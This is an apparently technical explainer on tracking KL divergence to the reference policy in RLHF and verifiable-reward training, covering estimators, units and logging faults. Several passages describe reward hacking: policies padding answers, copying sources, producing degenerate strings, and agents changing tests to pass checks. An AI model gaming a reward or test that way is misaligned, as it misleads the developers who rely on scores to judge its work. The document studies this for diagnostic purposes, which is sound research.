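# KL divergence to the reference policy as a diagnostic in RLHF-style training

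## Reinforcement learning on a learned reward, and how it is exploited

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model with scores instead of worked examples. The model writes responses, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the kinds of response that received high grades more likely. During training, developers log the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to the reference policy, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the model that training started with. They track it because the grades are imperfect, and enough training against an imperfect grade tends to produce responses that score well but are not good.

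Developers apply RLHF after two earlier stages of training. They first pretrain the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) on a very large body of text. Then they fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain that developers go on to RLHF because people often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to imitate.

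### One training step

Reinforcement learning has its own word for the model in training: the policy. Here that means a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

In each step, the training program draws a batch of prompts from a dataset, and the policy samples a response to each, one token at a time. A scorer then assigns a number to each finished response. The scorer may be a reward model (a second neural network trained to predict human judgments), another language model acting as judge, or a program that compares the answer with a known correct one. Finally, a policy-gradient update adjusts the policy's weights to make responses that scored better than expected more likely and those that scored worse less likely.

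Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses an extra network to estimate the expected score, and it clips the objective to remove the incentive for moving a token's probability far from its previous value in one update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clip but replaces the network's estimate with the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt. This saves a good deal of memory, because the extra network is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

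Suppose the policy answers one maths problem four times, and the one right answer scores 1 while the three wrong ones score 0. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so the right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four answers are right, every weight is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. Real batches are much larger. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drew 512 prompts at a time, sampled 16 responses to each and made 16 updates before sampling again.

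The clip limits only a single round of updates. With the common setting of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to about 0.012 before the incentive to push it further disappears. The next round starts from 0.012, so twenty-two such rises in a row would raise its probability above one half.

To have a fixed point to measure from, developers keep a frozen copy of an earlier model, usually the one from which reinforcement learning began. This copy is the reference policy. In RLHF it is typically the model produced by the demonstration stage, though Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint can also serve. Developers need a separate copy because training overwrites the weights it starts from. During the run, the program uses the reference policy only to compute the probability of each token in the responses the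 policy has written.

### Why the score is only a proxy

A reward model is trained on comparisons in which labellers see two responses to a prompt and pick one. It learns to produce scores whose difference predicts the pick. Under the usual formula, the higher-scoring response should be picked about 73% of the time if the gap is one point, and about 88% if it is two. Only the gaps matter, since adding ten to every score would change no prediction.

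Developers want to maximise the true reward, the actual quality of the response, but nobody can compute it, so training maximises a proxy reward instead. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects the resulting problems to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, a higher proxy reward tends to mean a better response. Later, the policy produces kinds of response that were rare in the reward model's training data, and their scores depend mostly on surface features that used to correlate with quality.

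For example, a reward model for answers to cooking questions might be trained on comparisons in which the longer answers were mostly better, because they included details such as the oven temperature and a warning about raw eggs. A preference for longer answers fits this data as well as a preference for more complete ones, and length is easier to detect. The policy then starts to write longer answers. At first they contain more useful information, but later they are padded with repeated introductions, compliments on the question and long lists of butter substitutes. The score keeps rising because the data contained few long, bad answers from which the reward model could have learned that length alone doesn't make an answer better.

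Real reward models behave much like this one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether their reward model preferred the improved versions. When the edits made a summary shorter, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for human judges. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and Xu (2023) found in three settings that gains in reward came largely from longer responses. They also trained with a reward that measured only length, and this reproduced most of the improvement over the supervised model. Either the starting models' responses were too short, or the evaluations also favoured length.

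The human labels can also be at fault. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a policy to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% and 96% of the time, respectively. The policy mostly copied from the source, and on news articles 98% of its sentences were copied whole. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not told them to penalise copying, and they suspected that some labellers checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. The reward model may have predicted the labels well enough, but the labels differed from what the researchers wanted.

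Reward exploitation, which most papers call reward hacking, means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not raise the true reward. A single padded answer can be an instance. Overoptimisation is the stage of a training run in which proxy reward still rises while true reward falls. A policy can exploit the reward often before training reaches that stage. The largest policy trained by Stiennon and colleagues wrote longer summaries than the human-written ones. Some of the extra length may have been padding and some useful coverage. Correcting for length lowered the policy's win rate by about five percentage points, but labellers still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time, so the policy had improved overall. When the same team optimised harder against an earlier reward model, quality fell, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

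Usage in the literature is looser than this. Wang and colleagues cite a formal definition that limits "reward hacking" to cases where the true reward falls, but they count padding, flattery and invented reasoning as forms of it, and treat overoptimisation as their combined effect.

### Where the practice came from

Researchers were measuring distance to the starting model before large language models existed. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs, then used reinforcement learning to make it follow rules from a composition textbook. They did not regard the rules as a complete account of good music, and they wrote that hand-made rewards often "cannot be fully trusted". So they kept a fixed copy of the original network and penalised divergence from it, an idea from a branch of control theory.

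It worked reasonably well. The share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% to almost nothing, and listeners preferred the new melodies. For comparison, the team trained one model on the rules alone. The original network gave that model's notes an average probability of about 0.026, which is what random picks among the 38 possible actions would get. The same paper also reports early examples of reward exploitation. When the team moved on to generating drug-like molecules, the model learned to score well by repeating the single-atom molecule "N" or writing long chains of carbon. The researchers added penalties by hand to prevent both.

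Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and replaced hand-written rules with a reward model trained on human choices. They credited Jaques for the KL constraint, which they used partly to keep the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model was valid. Without the constraint, a policy trained only to maximize a sentiment classifier's score produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly".

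A year later Stiennon and colleagues scaled the method up to models with 6.7 billion parameters. They wrote that the penalty encourages the policy to explore and deters it from collapsing onto one kind of output, and that it also keeps responses similar to those the reward model saw in training. Labellers preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size, which helps explain why others copied the method. According to Lambert, limiting divergence from a reference policy is still the most common way to restrain RLHF as of 2026.

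### Preferences and automatic checks

Everything so far concerns rewards learned from human preferences. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards instead scores responses with a program that checks, for example, whether a maths answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests.

Divergence from the reference is a reason for suspicion when the reward is learned, because a reward model is reliable only near the responses it was trained on, but a program that compares two integers works equally well at any distance. A model that is learning to write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers also has to move far from where it started. *DAPO* drops the KL penalty for this last reason. Its system reached 50% on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam, against 30% for plain GRPO on the same base model. This is weak evidence about the penalty, because the paper attributes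 the gain to five other changes and does not test removing the penalty separately.

Papers still differ on whether to include the KL penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, omits it. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) keeps it in the objective with a weight that may be zero. Logging the KL divergence may be useful even without a penalty. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which a closely related divergence, measured only on the new task, correlated strongly (R² = 0.96) with how much a model had forgotten its older skills.

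An automatic check is still a proxy. A test suite covers only the cases somebody thought of, and a check on the final answer ignores how the model got there. An agent that can edit files may also be able to change the tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave identical tool-use tasks to two related models and found exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had gone through heavy reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The paper calls this strong evidence of an association between reinforcement learning and exploitation, while *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that repeats the figures, calls it suggestive. The survey's wording seems more accurate, because the result comes from one pair of models, and DeepSeek-V3 had some GRPO training of its own, so the comparison is between two recipes that both include reinforcement learning.

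### Three jobs for one number

Developers first use the divergence during training as a penalty. They subtract an amount proportional to it from the reward, so a response far from anything the reference policy would write needs a higher reward to compensate. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference, but not in which direction. Ziegler and colleagues discovered this when a coding error reversed the sign of their reward while the penalty still kept the policy writing natural language. The next morning they found that the model wrote fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt, because they had told their labellers to rate such text lowest.

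KL divergence also measures how much optimisation the policy has undergone. The number of training steps is a poor measure of this, since the size of a step depends on the learning rate, the batch and the penalty. Even runs with the same penalty weight but different random seeds can end at quite different divergences, and Ziegler and colleagues complained that this makes them hard to compare. Plotting reward against divergence puts such runs on a common scale.

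The third use of the divergence is as an alarm. It is easy to track, and a policy that has collapsed into repetition or begun to switch languages will usually have moved far from its reference. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), a paper on steering the style of generated text, discarded every run whose final divergence exceeded 20 because larger values had coincided with repetitive reward hacking. The paper does not derive this threshold, which is specific to its models and task.

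## What the KL divergence between policy and reference measures

For any prompt, the policy and the reference each assign a probability to every possible response. The log-ratio of a response is the logarithm of the policy's probability minus the logarithm of the reference's. If the policy is twice as likely as the reference to write a response, the log-ratio is log 2, or about 0.69, and if it is half as likely, the log-ratio is about −0.69.

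The KL divergence for that prompt is the average log-ratio over responses drawn from the policy. Writing p(y) for the policy's probability of response y and q(y) for the reference's,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · (log p(y) − log q(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible responses. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Developers then average the result over a set of prompts.

The KL divergence is never negative, although the log-ratio for a single response can be, as Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. The divergence is zero only when the two models give every response the same probability. Because there are infinitely many possible responses, nobody can compute the sum exactly for two neural language models, so developers estimate it from samples.

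### From responses to tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its next-token probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the log-ratio of a response is therefore the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. At any one position, the average log-ratio over the tokens that the policy might write next is itself a KL divergence, this time between two distributions over the vocabulary. This gives the chain rule:

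KL(p ‖ q) = E [ Σ KL(p(next token | h) ‖ q(next token | h)) ].

Here h is the prompt and the response so far, the sum runs over positions, and E is the average over responses drawn from the policy.

Suppose every response is two tokens long and A and B are the only tokens. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5 at both positions. Training has raised the policy's probability of A to 0.9 at the first position and changed nothing at the second.

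| Response | Policy | Reference | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.45 | 0.25 | +0.588 |
| AB | 0.45 | 0.25 | +0.588 |
| BA | 0.05 | 0.25 | −1.609 |
| BB | 0.05 | 0.25 | −1.609 |

The policy starts with A 90% of the time, so the divergence is 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368 nats. The token-by-token calculation gives the same answer, with 0.368 from the first position and zero from the second.

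The average is taken over the policy's own text, so a change contributes to the KL in proportion to how often the policy reaches the context where it occurs. If training had also shifted the second token's probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, this would add 0.1 × 0.368 = 0.037 nats if the shift occurred only after a B, and 0.9 × 0.368 = 0.331 nats if it occurred only after an A.

### Which tokens count

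The sum covers every token the policy generated, including any written reasoning before the answer and the special token that ends the response. The end token is included because the policy also determines when to stop. If a policy has learned to stop sooner and has changed in no other way, it is slightly less likely than the reference to continue at each position, so the tokens before the end have negative log-ratios. A program that skipped the end token would compute a negative divergence for this policy.

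The KL divergence calculation excludes the prompt, since neither model generated it, and padding, the filler that programs add to make all the responses in a batch equally long. The PPO code in Lambert's textbook masks padding positions, which could otherwise add KL penalties to the reward.

Agents complicate this, because their transcripts mix the model's text with text from tools. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to call a search engine while reasoning and inserted the retrieved passages into the transcript. It left the retrieved tokens out of both the policy-gradient objective and the KL term. The definition of KL divergence supports this choice. The search engine returns the same passages for a given query whichever model wrote it, so its contribution cancels when one model's log-probability for the transcript is subtracted from the other's. Both models still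 read the passages, and their later tokens may differ as a result, so those tokens count toward the divergence.

### The two directions

Swapping the two models gives a different number. If we draw responses from the reference and subtract the policy's log-probability from the reference's, the two-token example gives 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = 0.511 nats. A true distance would be the same in both directions, so Lambert notes that the common phrase "KL distance" is only colloquial.

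Papers usually call the version with the policy first the reverse KL, and the version with the reference first the forward KL. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) explains that these names assume one distribution is a fixed reference and the other is being trained. In RLHF, "the KL" alone nearly always means the reverse KL.

The gap between the reverse and forward KL grows as the policy writes B less often. When the policy writes A with probability 0.999, the reverse KL is 0.685 nats. It cannot exceed log 2, or 0.693, because even a policy that always writes A is only twice as likely to do so as the reference. The forward KL is already 2.76 nats and has no upper limit, because half of the reference's responses start with B, which the policy almost never writes.

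If the reference gives A a probability of 0.999 and B 0.001, and training has moved the policy to 0.5 for each, the reverse KL is 2.76 nats and the forward KL is 0.685. The reverse KL is therefore sensitive to a policy that often produces what the reference almost never would, and much less sensitive to one that stops producing things the reference often did. Researchers therefore call the reverse KL mode-seeking, because a policy can concentrate on one of the reference's common outputs without raising it much, and call the forward KL mode-covering. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) tried both as penalties while training a small model on mathematics. The reverse KL worked better, probably because the forward KL kept the policy's choices more random than the task required.

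A low reverse KL can thus hide a loss of variety. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both directions in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They trained it until just before its score on a held-out competition exam began to fall, took that checkpoint as the reference, and continued for 100 steps with KL penalties of different weights. Heavier penalties sharply reduced the reverse KL, the penalised quantity, but the forward KL fell much more slowly and stayed far larger. The researchers conclude that the policy had narrowed to a few "shortcut" patterns and dropped other ways of solving problems. Their measurements fit this explanation but don't establish it, since a policy can also have a large forward KL because it makes a small number of the reference's tokens extremely unlikely.

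The direction of the KL also matters for the link Shenfeld and colleagues found between divergence and forgetting. Lambert writes their formula with the original model first, which makes it a forward KL. To predict forgetting from that result, a developer would also have to sample responses from the reference, which ordinary training does not do.

### Totals and per-token averages

The 0.368 nats in the example is the total for a two-token response, which averages 0.184 nats per token. Either figure may appear as "KL" in training logs, and comparing a total from one run with an average from another is meaningless. An average of 0.02 nats per token amounts to a total of 1 nat over a 50-token summary and 40 nats over 2,000 tokens of reasoning.

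Whether the reported KL is a sum over the response or a per-token average depends largely on the software. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation describes a penalty that sums the per-token values over the response. GRPO implementations more often report an average, because the GRPO objective divides by response length. The version that Jin and colleagues use for search agents divides by only the number of tokens the model generated, so retrieved passages do not lower the average.

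The average also depends on how it is calculated. Suppose a batch contains a 10-token response whose log-ratios add up to 1 nat and a 1,000-token response whose log-ratios add up to 10. In the objectives that Huang and colleagues set out, GRPO averages within each response and then across responses, while DAPO pools all the tokens. Applied to the log-ratios, GRPO's method gives 0.1 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.055. DAPO's method gives 11 divided by 1,010, or about 0.011, which is about a fifth of GRPO's figure for the same batch.

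Some logs also include a KL divergence that doesn't involve the reference. The Hugging Face trainer records "objective/kl", which compares the policy with the reference, and "policy/approxkl_avg", which compares the policy with its previous version. The second figure, like PPO's clip, covers only one round of updates, so it can stay close to zero while the policy moves far from the reference.

### How large is a nat?

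Suppose a policy samples responses from the reference until one passes some test, then returns that one. If a fraction w of the reference's responses pass, each passing response becomes 1/w times as likely, so the divergence is log(1/w). OpenAI's blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives this result. At 2 nats, such a policy always does what the reference would have done about one time in seven, and at 10 nats, what it would have done about one time in 22,000.

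Researchers more often use best-of-n sampling as the yardstick. This method samples n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The standard formula for the KL divergence between the resulting policy and the reference is log n − (n−1)/n.

| n | Divergence by the formula (nats) |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

The formula comes from ranking the responses by score. Let u be the fraction of the reference's responses that score below a particular response. Once sampled, that response is selected if the other n−1 samples all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. Since any of the n samples could be the one selected, selection multiplies the response's probability by n·uⁿ⁻¹. For a response at the top of the ranking, this factor is n and the log-ratio is log n. Most selected responses rank slightly below the top, so the average log-ratio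 is log n − (n−1)/n, where the subtracted term is close to 1 when n is large.

Best-of-n also shows how much the two directions of KL can differ. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the forward KL as n − 1 − log n, which is 12.2 nats at n = 16 and 992 at n = 1,000. Selecting the best of 16 makes a response of median score about 2,000 times less likely, and the forward KL is sensitive to this suppression.

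Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the formula as exact, as did Stiennon and colleagues before them. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better answer every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, but the formula grows without limit as n increases.

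Mroueh shows that the formula is exact if there are infinitely many possible responses, each response has its own score, and the scores under the reference have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution. A model with a maximum response length has only finitely many responses, so in practice the formula always overstates the divergence, though often by a negligible amount. According to Beirami and colleagues, if no response has a probability above δ and no two responses tie, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. If δ is one in a million, this bound is less than 0.0005 nats at n = 16 but about 2 nats at n = 1,000.

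The formula is least accurate on prompts with few plausible answers. When Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already quite inaccurate at n of about 20. Pass-or-fail graders cause a similar problem because many responses tie. If a quarter of the reference's answers to a maths problem are correct and ties are broken at random, best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.32 nats, but the formula gives 1.84. Published comparisons that rely on the formula therefore understate how much reward best-of-n gains per nat.

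The comparison with best-of-n sampling only indicates how large a KL value is. Reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same reward, so 6 nats represents a different amount of optimisation in each method.

### What the number leaves out

The divergence weights a change by its probability, regardless of its consequences. In the two-token example, the divergence is 0.368 nats whether A and B are "big" and "large" or "approve" and "reject" in a model that screens loan applications. Gao and colleagues observe that some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the true reward, while very small, well-targeted changes can alter its behaviour substantially while increasing the divergence only slightly. A behaviour that remains rare adds little to the divergence, even if it is very harmful.

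The measured KL also depends on which prompts it is averaged over. If the divergence is 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest, the average is 0.1 nats. Developers who look only at the average cannot distinguish this from a divergence of 0.1 nats on every prompt. An average over the training prompts is also a poor guide to how the policy has changed on kinds of prompts that are missing from the dataset.

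The sampling temperature also affects the figure. Temperatures below 1 make a model's choices more predictable, and temperatures above 1 make them more random. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes training runs that sampled at 0.7. At that temperature, the example policy's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.96 and 0.04, while the reference's stay even. The divergence therefore rises from 0.368 to 0.52 nats with no change to the weights. If the program samples at 0.7 but computes the log-ratios from the unadjusted probabilities, it gets 0.50 nats, which is not the divergence at a temperature of either 0.7 or 1.

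Finally, the divergence depends on the reference. Huang and colleagues include an optional step that periodically replaces the reference with the current policy. Each reset drops the divergence to zero, although the policy itself has not changed. Adding the divergences from before and after a reset does not give the divergence from the original reference. Suppose the example policy had raised the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9 before a reset and then to 0.99. The logged divergence would be 0.368 nats before the reset and 0.071 after it, which add up to 0.439, but the divergence from the original reference is 0.637. To know how far the policy has moved over the whole run, developers have to keep the original reference and measure against it directly.

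## Estimating the divergence from sampled responses

Training programs estimate the divergence from samples because summing over every possible response is infeasible. The policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch, and then both the policy and the reference policy compute a log-probability for every token in that response. Subtracting the reference policy's total log-probability from the policy's gives the log-ratio for the response, and the average log-ratio over the batch is the estimate.

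Estimating the divergence from sampled responses takes little computation, because the program needs only one number per token from each model, but the estimate is noisy, because a batch may hold only a few hundred responses. An estimator therefore needs to be checked for both bias (how far off it would be on average over many batches) and variance (how much it varies from one batch to the next).

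### Three estimators

Schulman's blog post *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020) described the three estimators that training libraries commonly use. All three are calculated from r, the reference's probability for a sample divided by the policy's. In the two-token example, the policy starts with A 90% of the time and the reference 50% of the time, so at the first position r is about 0.556 for A and 5 for B.

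| Estimator | Formula | A | B | Average | Bias | Sign of one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log r | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | None | Either |
| k2 | ½(log r)² | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | Usually some | Never negative |
| k3 | r − 1 − log r | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | None | Never negative |

The averages weight A by 0.9 and B by 0.1, because the policy draws the samples. The true divergence is 0.368 nats.

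k1 is simply the log-ratio. k2 squares it, which removes the sign but also changes the average. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, the average of k2 is half the variance of the log-ratio plus half the square of the divergence. This comes close to the divergence when the two models are nearly identical, because the variance is then about twice the divergence. Further apart, the match fails. In the example k2 is 23% too low. When Schulman tested it on two bell curves with a divergence of 0.5 nats, it was 25% too high, so no fixed correction would repair it.

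k3 adds r − 1 to k1. Over the policy's own samples this extra term averages zero (here 0.9 × −0.444 + 0.1 × 4), so k3 has the same average as k1. When the models are close, the extra term also cancels most of k1's noise. For two bell curves with a divergence of 0.005 nats, Schulman found a standard deviation of 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k3. To get within about 10% of the truth, a developer would need some 40,000 samples with k1 and 200 with k3. At 0.5 nats the advantage had almost gone, with standard deviations of 2 and 1.7 times the true value. In the two-token example k3 is slightly noisier than k1.

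The averages of k1 and k3 differ by the average of r − 1, which should be close to zero in a large batch. If it isn't, either the batch has missed some rare samples or the tokens did not come from the distribution that the program scored. An estimator that gives the right value for logging can still push training in the wrong direction when used as a penalty.

### Negative readings

A response that starts with B has a k1 of −1.609, and the policy writes such a response 10% of the time. The average k1 over a batch of ten responses is negative if three or more start with B, which happens about 7% of the time.

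Negative readings are much more common early in training. Suppose the policy's probability of A has only moved from 0.5 to 0.51. The true divergence is 0.0002 nats, but the log-ratios are about +0.02 and −0.02, so even the average over 1,000 samples is negative more than a third of the time. Small negative k1 values are therefore often logged in the first steps of a run and don't mean that something is wrong.

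Some programs might replace negative estimates with zero. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, warns that this clipping makes an unbiased estimate biased. In the two-token example, clipping each single-response estimate would raise the average from 0.368 to 0.529 nats.

If the estimate stays negative over many batches, the program must be scoring text that the current policy did not write, or counting the wrong tokens, because the true divergence cannot be negative and sampling noise averages out.

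### The Rao–Blackwell estimator

k1 uses only the token that the policy happened to choose at each position, although both models computed probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Amini and colleagues use the rest with a standard statistical method called Rao–Blackwellisation, which replaces a random quantity by its average wherever that average can be calculated.

For a response y, let hₜ be the prompt and the tokens before position t. Then

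k1 = Σₜ [ log p(yₜ | hₜ) − log q(yₜ | hₜ) ].

Now hold hₜ fixed and average the term for position t over every token v that the policy might have written there:

RB = Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | hₜ) · [ log p(v | hₜ) − log q(v | hₜ) ].

The inner sum is the exact next-token divergence at that position. Averaging the terms this way keeps the estimator unbiased and removes the noise from the choice of token at each position, leaving only the noise from the contexts the policy happened to reach. The estimate is never negative because every inner sum is a KL divergence.

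In the two-token example, a single response gives an estimate of exactly 0.368 nats, whichever token it starts with. If the policy had also shifted its second token, but only after a B, the estimate would be 0.368 for a response starting with A and 0.736 for one starting with B. Averaged over the policy's responses, the estimate would be 0.405, the correct total.

Amini and colleagues tested the estimators on a GPT-2 model that wrote movie reviews. They tuned it towards positive reviews with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model, and measured its divergence from the untuned version. They used the first few words of 512 reviews as prompts and sampled 4,000 continuations of each. These are the averages and standard deviations, in nats:

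| Estimator | One response per prompt | Ten responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| k3 on whole responses | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| Rao–Blackwell | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

The figures aggregate over prompts. If the ±0.16 is the standard deviation of an average over 512 independent prompts, the log-ratio of a single response has a standard deviation of about 3.6 nats, so one response gives a very noisy estimate of the divergence. Reducing the spread from 0.16 to 0.11 roughly halves the variance, which is about the same effect as doubling the number of responses.

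The extra arithmetic takes little compute compared with running the models, but memory can be a problem. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) puts modern vocabularies at 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. With a 130,000-token vocabulary, storing both models' full distributions for one 2,000-token response takes about 2 gigabytes. A program that only logs the estimate can process a few positions at a time and discard their distributions, but one that trains on the estimate has to keep more of them.

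Zhang and Ba's lower-compute version calculates the sum exactly for the most likely tokens (32 in most of their experiments) and estimates the remainder from one extra sampled token, so the estimate stays unbiased. Another shortcut merges the unlikely tokens into a single category. Zhang shows that this understates the divergence by the probability of the merged group times the divergence within it.

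*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) compared several estimators inside a training loop and found that Rao–Blackwellisation added complexity without a measurable gain. For a log that averages thousands of responses per step, k1 is probably good enough. The Rao–Blackwellised estimator is more useful for periodic measurements on a few hundred prompts.

### Why k3 can fail badly

r becomes very large when the policy writes something that the reference would have been far more likely to write. Suppose training has raised the policy's probability of A to 0.999. For B, r is then 500 and k3 is 493. For A, k3 is only 0.193. The average is still correct at 0.685 nats, but 72% of it comes from a token that appears once in a thousand samples. Most batches of 100 contain no B and read 0.193. A batch with one B reads 5.1. k1 gives 0.692 and 0.623 for the same two batches.

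This is worse for whole responses, because a response's r is the product of its tokens' r values. If twenty tokens are each twice as likely under the reference as under the policy, and the rest are equally likely under both, the response's r is about a million, and so is its k3. Summing k3 over the tokens instead gives 6.1 nats.

This explains the ±2.54 in the GPT-2 experiment. Amini and colleagues traced the large values to prompts on which the tuned model occasionally wrote a negative review, something the original model did often. They attribute the low average of 6.28 to numerical instability in computing the ratio, but it could also occur because the sample missed some rare responses with enormous r. At a divergence near 7 nats, r is around 0.001 for a typical response, so k3 is almost exactly 1 nat below k1, and the two averages match only if the sample includes enough of those rare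 responses. The reported averages imply that r averaged about 0.52 over the samples, when it should have averaged 1.

That result does not apply to most training logs. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), developers commonly estimate a whole response's divergence by summing per-token estimates, and the KL term in GRPO also applies k3 to each token. The per-token sum has the same average as k3 on whole responses and usually much less variance. It can still jump when the policy samples a single token that training has made very unlikely, so one spike in k3 without a change in k1 is weak evidence of drift.

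### Measurement faults

A program can also estimate the wrong quantity. This is easiest to detect before the first update, when the policy and the reference normally have the same weights and every log-ratio should be zero. Some faults show up only once the two models' weights differ.

| Fault | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature differs between sampling and scoring | Divergence before the first update, or a lasting gap between k1 and k3 | Score both models at the sampling temperature |
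| Different engines for sampling and training | Small divergence before the first update; isolated tokens with extreme log-ratios | Rescore the sampled tokens in the training engine and compare |
| Stale samples | k1 low or negative while k3 is high; both improve when the sampler gets new weights | Sample a fresh batch from the current policy |
| Wrong mask | Reading changes with the amount of padding or tool output | Count the scored tokens and inspect a few responses token by token |
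| Averaging over tokens | Average falls as responses get longer | Plot the total per response and the length |
| Wrong reference | Large divergence before the first update, or one that never grows | Rescore a fixed set of texts with the reference during the run |

**Temperature.** Suppose the untrained policy and the reference both give one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The sampler runs at temperature 0.7 and returns probabilities of 0.958 and 0.042, while the program computes the reference's probabilities at temperature 1. The logged KL divergence then averages 0.024 nats per token, or 24 nats over 1,000 such tokens, although the models are identical.

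If the program samples at temperature 0.7 but scores both models at temperature 1, the first reading is correctly zero and the error appears later. In the two-token example, k1 would settle at 0.50 nats, the wrong value found earlier, and k3 at 0.24, and more data would not close the gap. Top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens, causes the same kind of mismatch. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) recommends that the sampler report probabilities from the distribution it drew from. The program then has to transform the reference's probabilities in the same way.

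**Numerical engines.** Most large training systems generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. The two programs assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to differences in low-level code, numerical precision, and the order in which numbers are added, which changes the rounding.

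The average gap is small, but the gap on individual tokens can be large. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found gaps close to 1 nat on some tokens of a small Qwen model. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes responses in which some tokens had a probability above 0.4 in the sampling engine and as low as 0.01 in the training engine, while the other tokens differed by about 0.001. If a program took the policy's log-probability from the sampling engine and the reference's from the training engine, one such token could add 3.7 nats of false divergence.

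Scoring both models in the training engine keeps this error out of the divergence, but it also hides the mismatch between engines, which can ruin a run. The *Diagnosing* paper compared ordinary GRPO training with a version whose two engines produced identical probabilities. In the ordinary run, reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, while k1 and k3 stayed close to their values in the matched run. Those estimators compared the policy with its previous version, not the reference, but scoring in the training engine would hide the mismatch in either case. The gap between engines therefore needs its own log entry, with both its mean and maximum.

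**Stale samples.** To save time, many systems keep sampling from an older copy of the policy while training continues. Suppose the older copy gives A a probability of 0.7 and the current policy gives it 0.9. On the older copy's samples, k1 averages −0.07 nats and k3 averages 0.82, while the true divergence is 0.368. The k3 value alone doesn't reveal the problem. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, k3 stays non-negative on tokens from another source but no longer estimates the KL divergence in either direction.

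Importance weights correct this by multiplying each sample's value by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old copy. In the example, this restores 0.368. The weight for a whole response is the product of its token ratios, so a few responses soon dominate the average. Weighting each token by its own ratio makes the estimate less variable, but it corrects only for the choice of the next token, and the contexts still follow the old copy's distribution.

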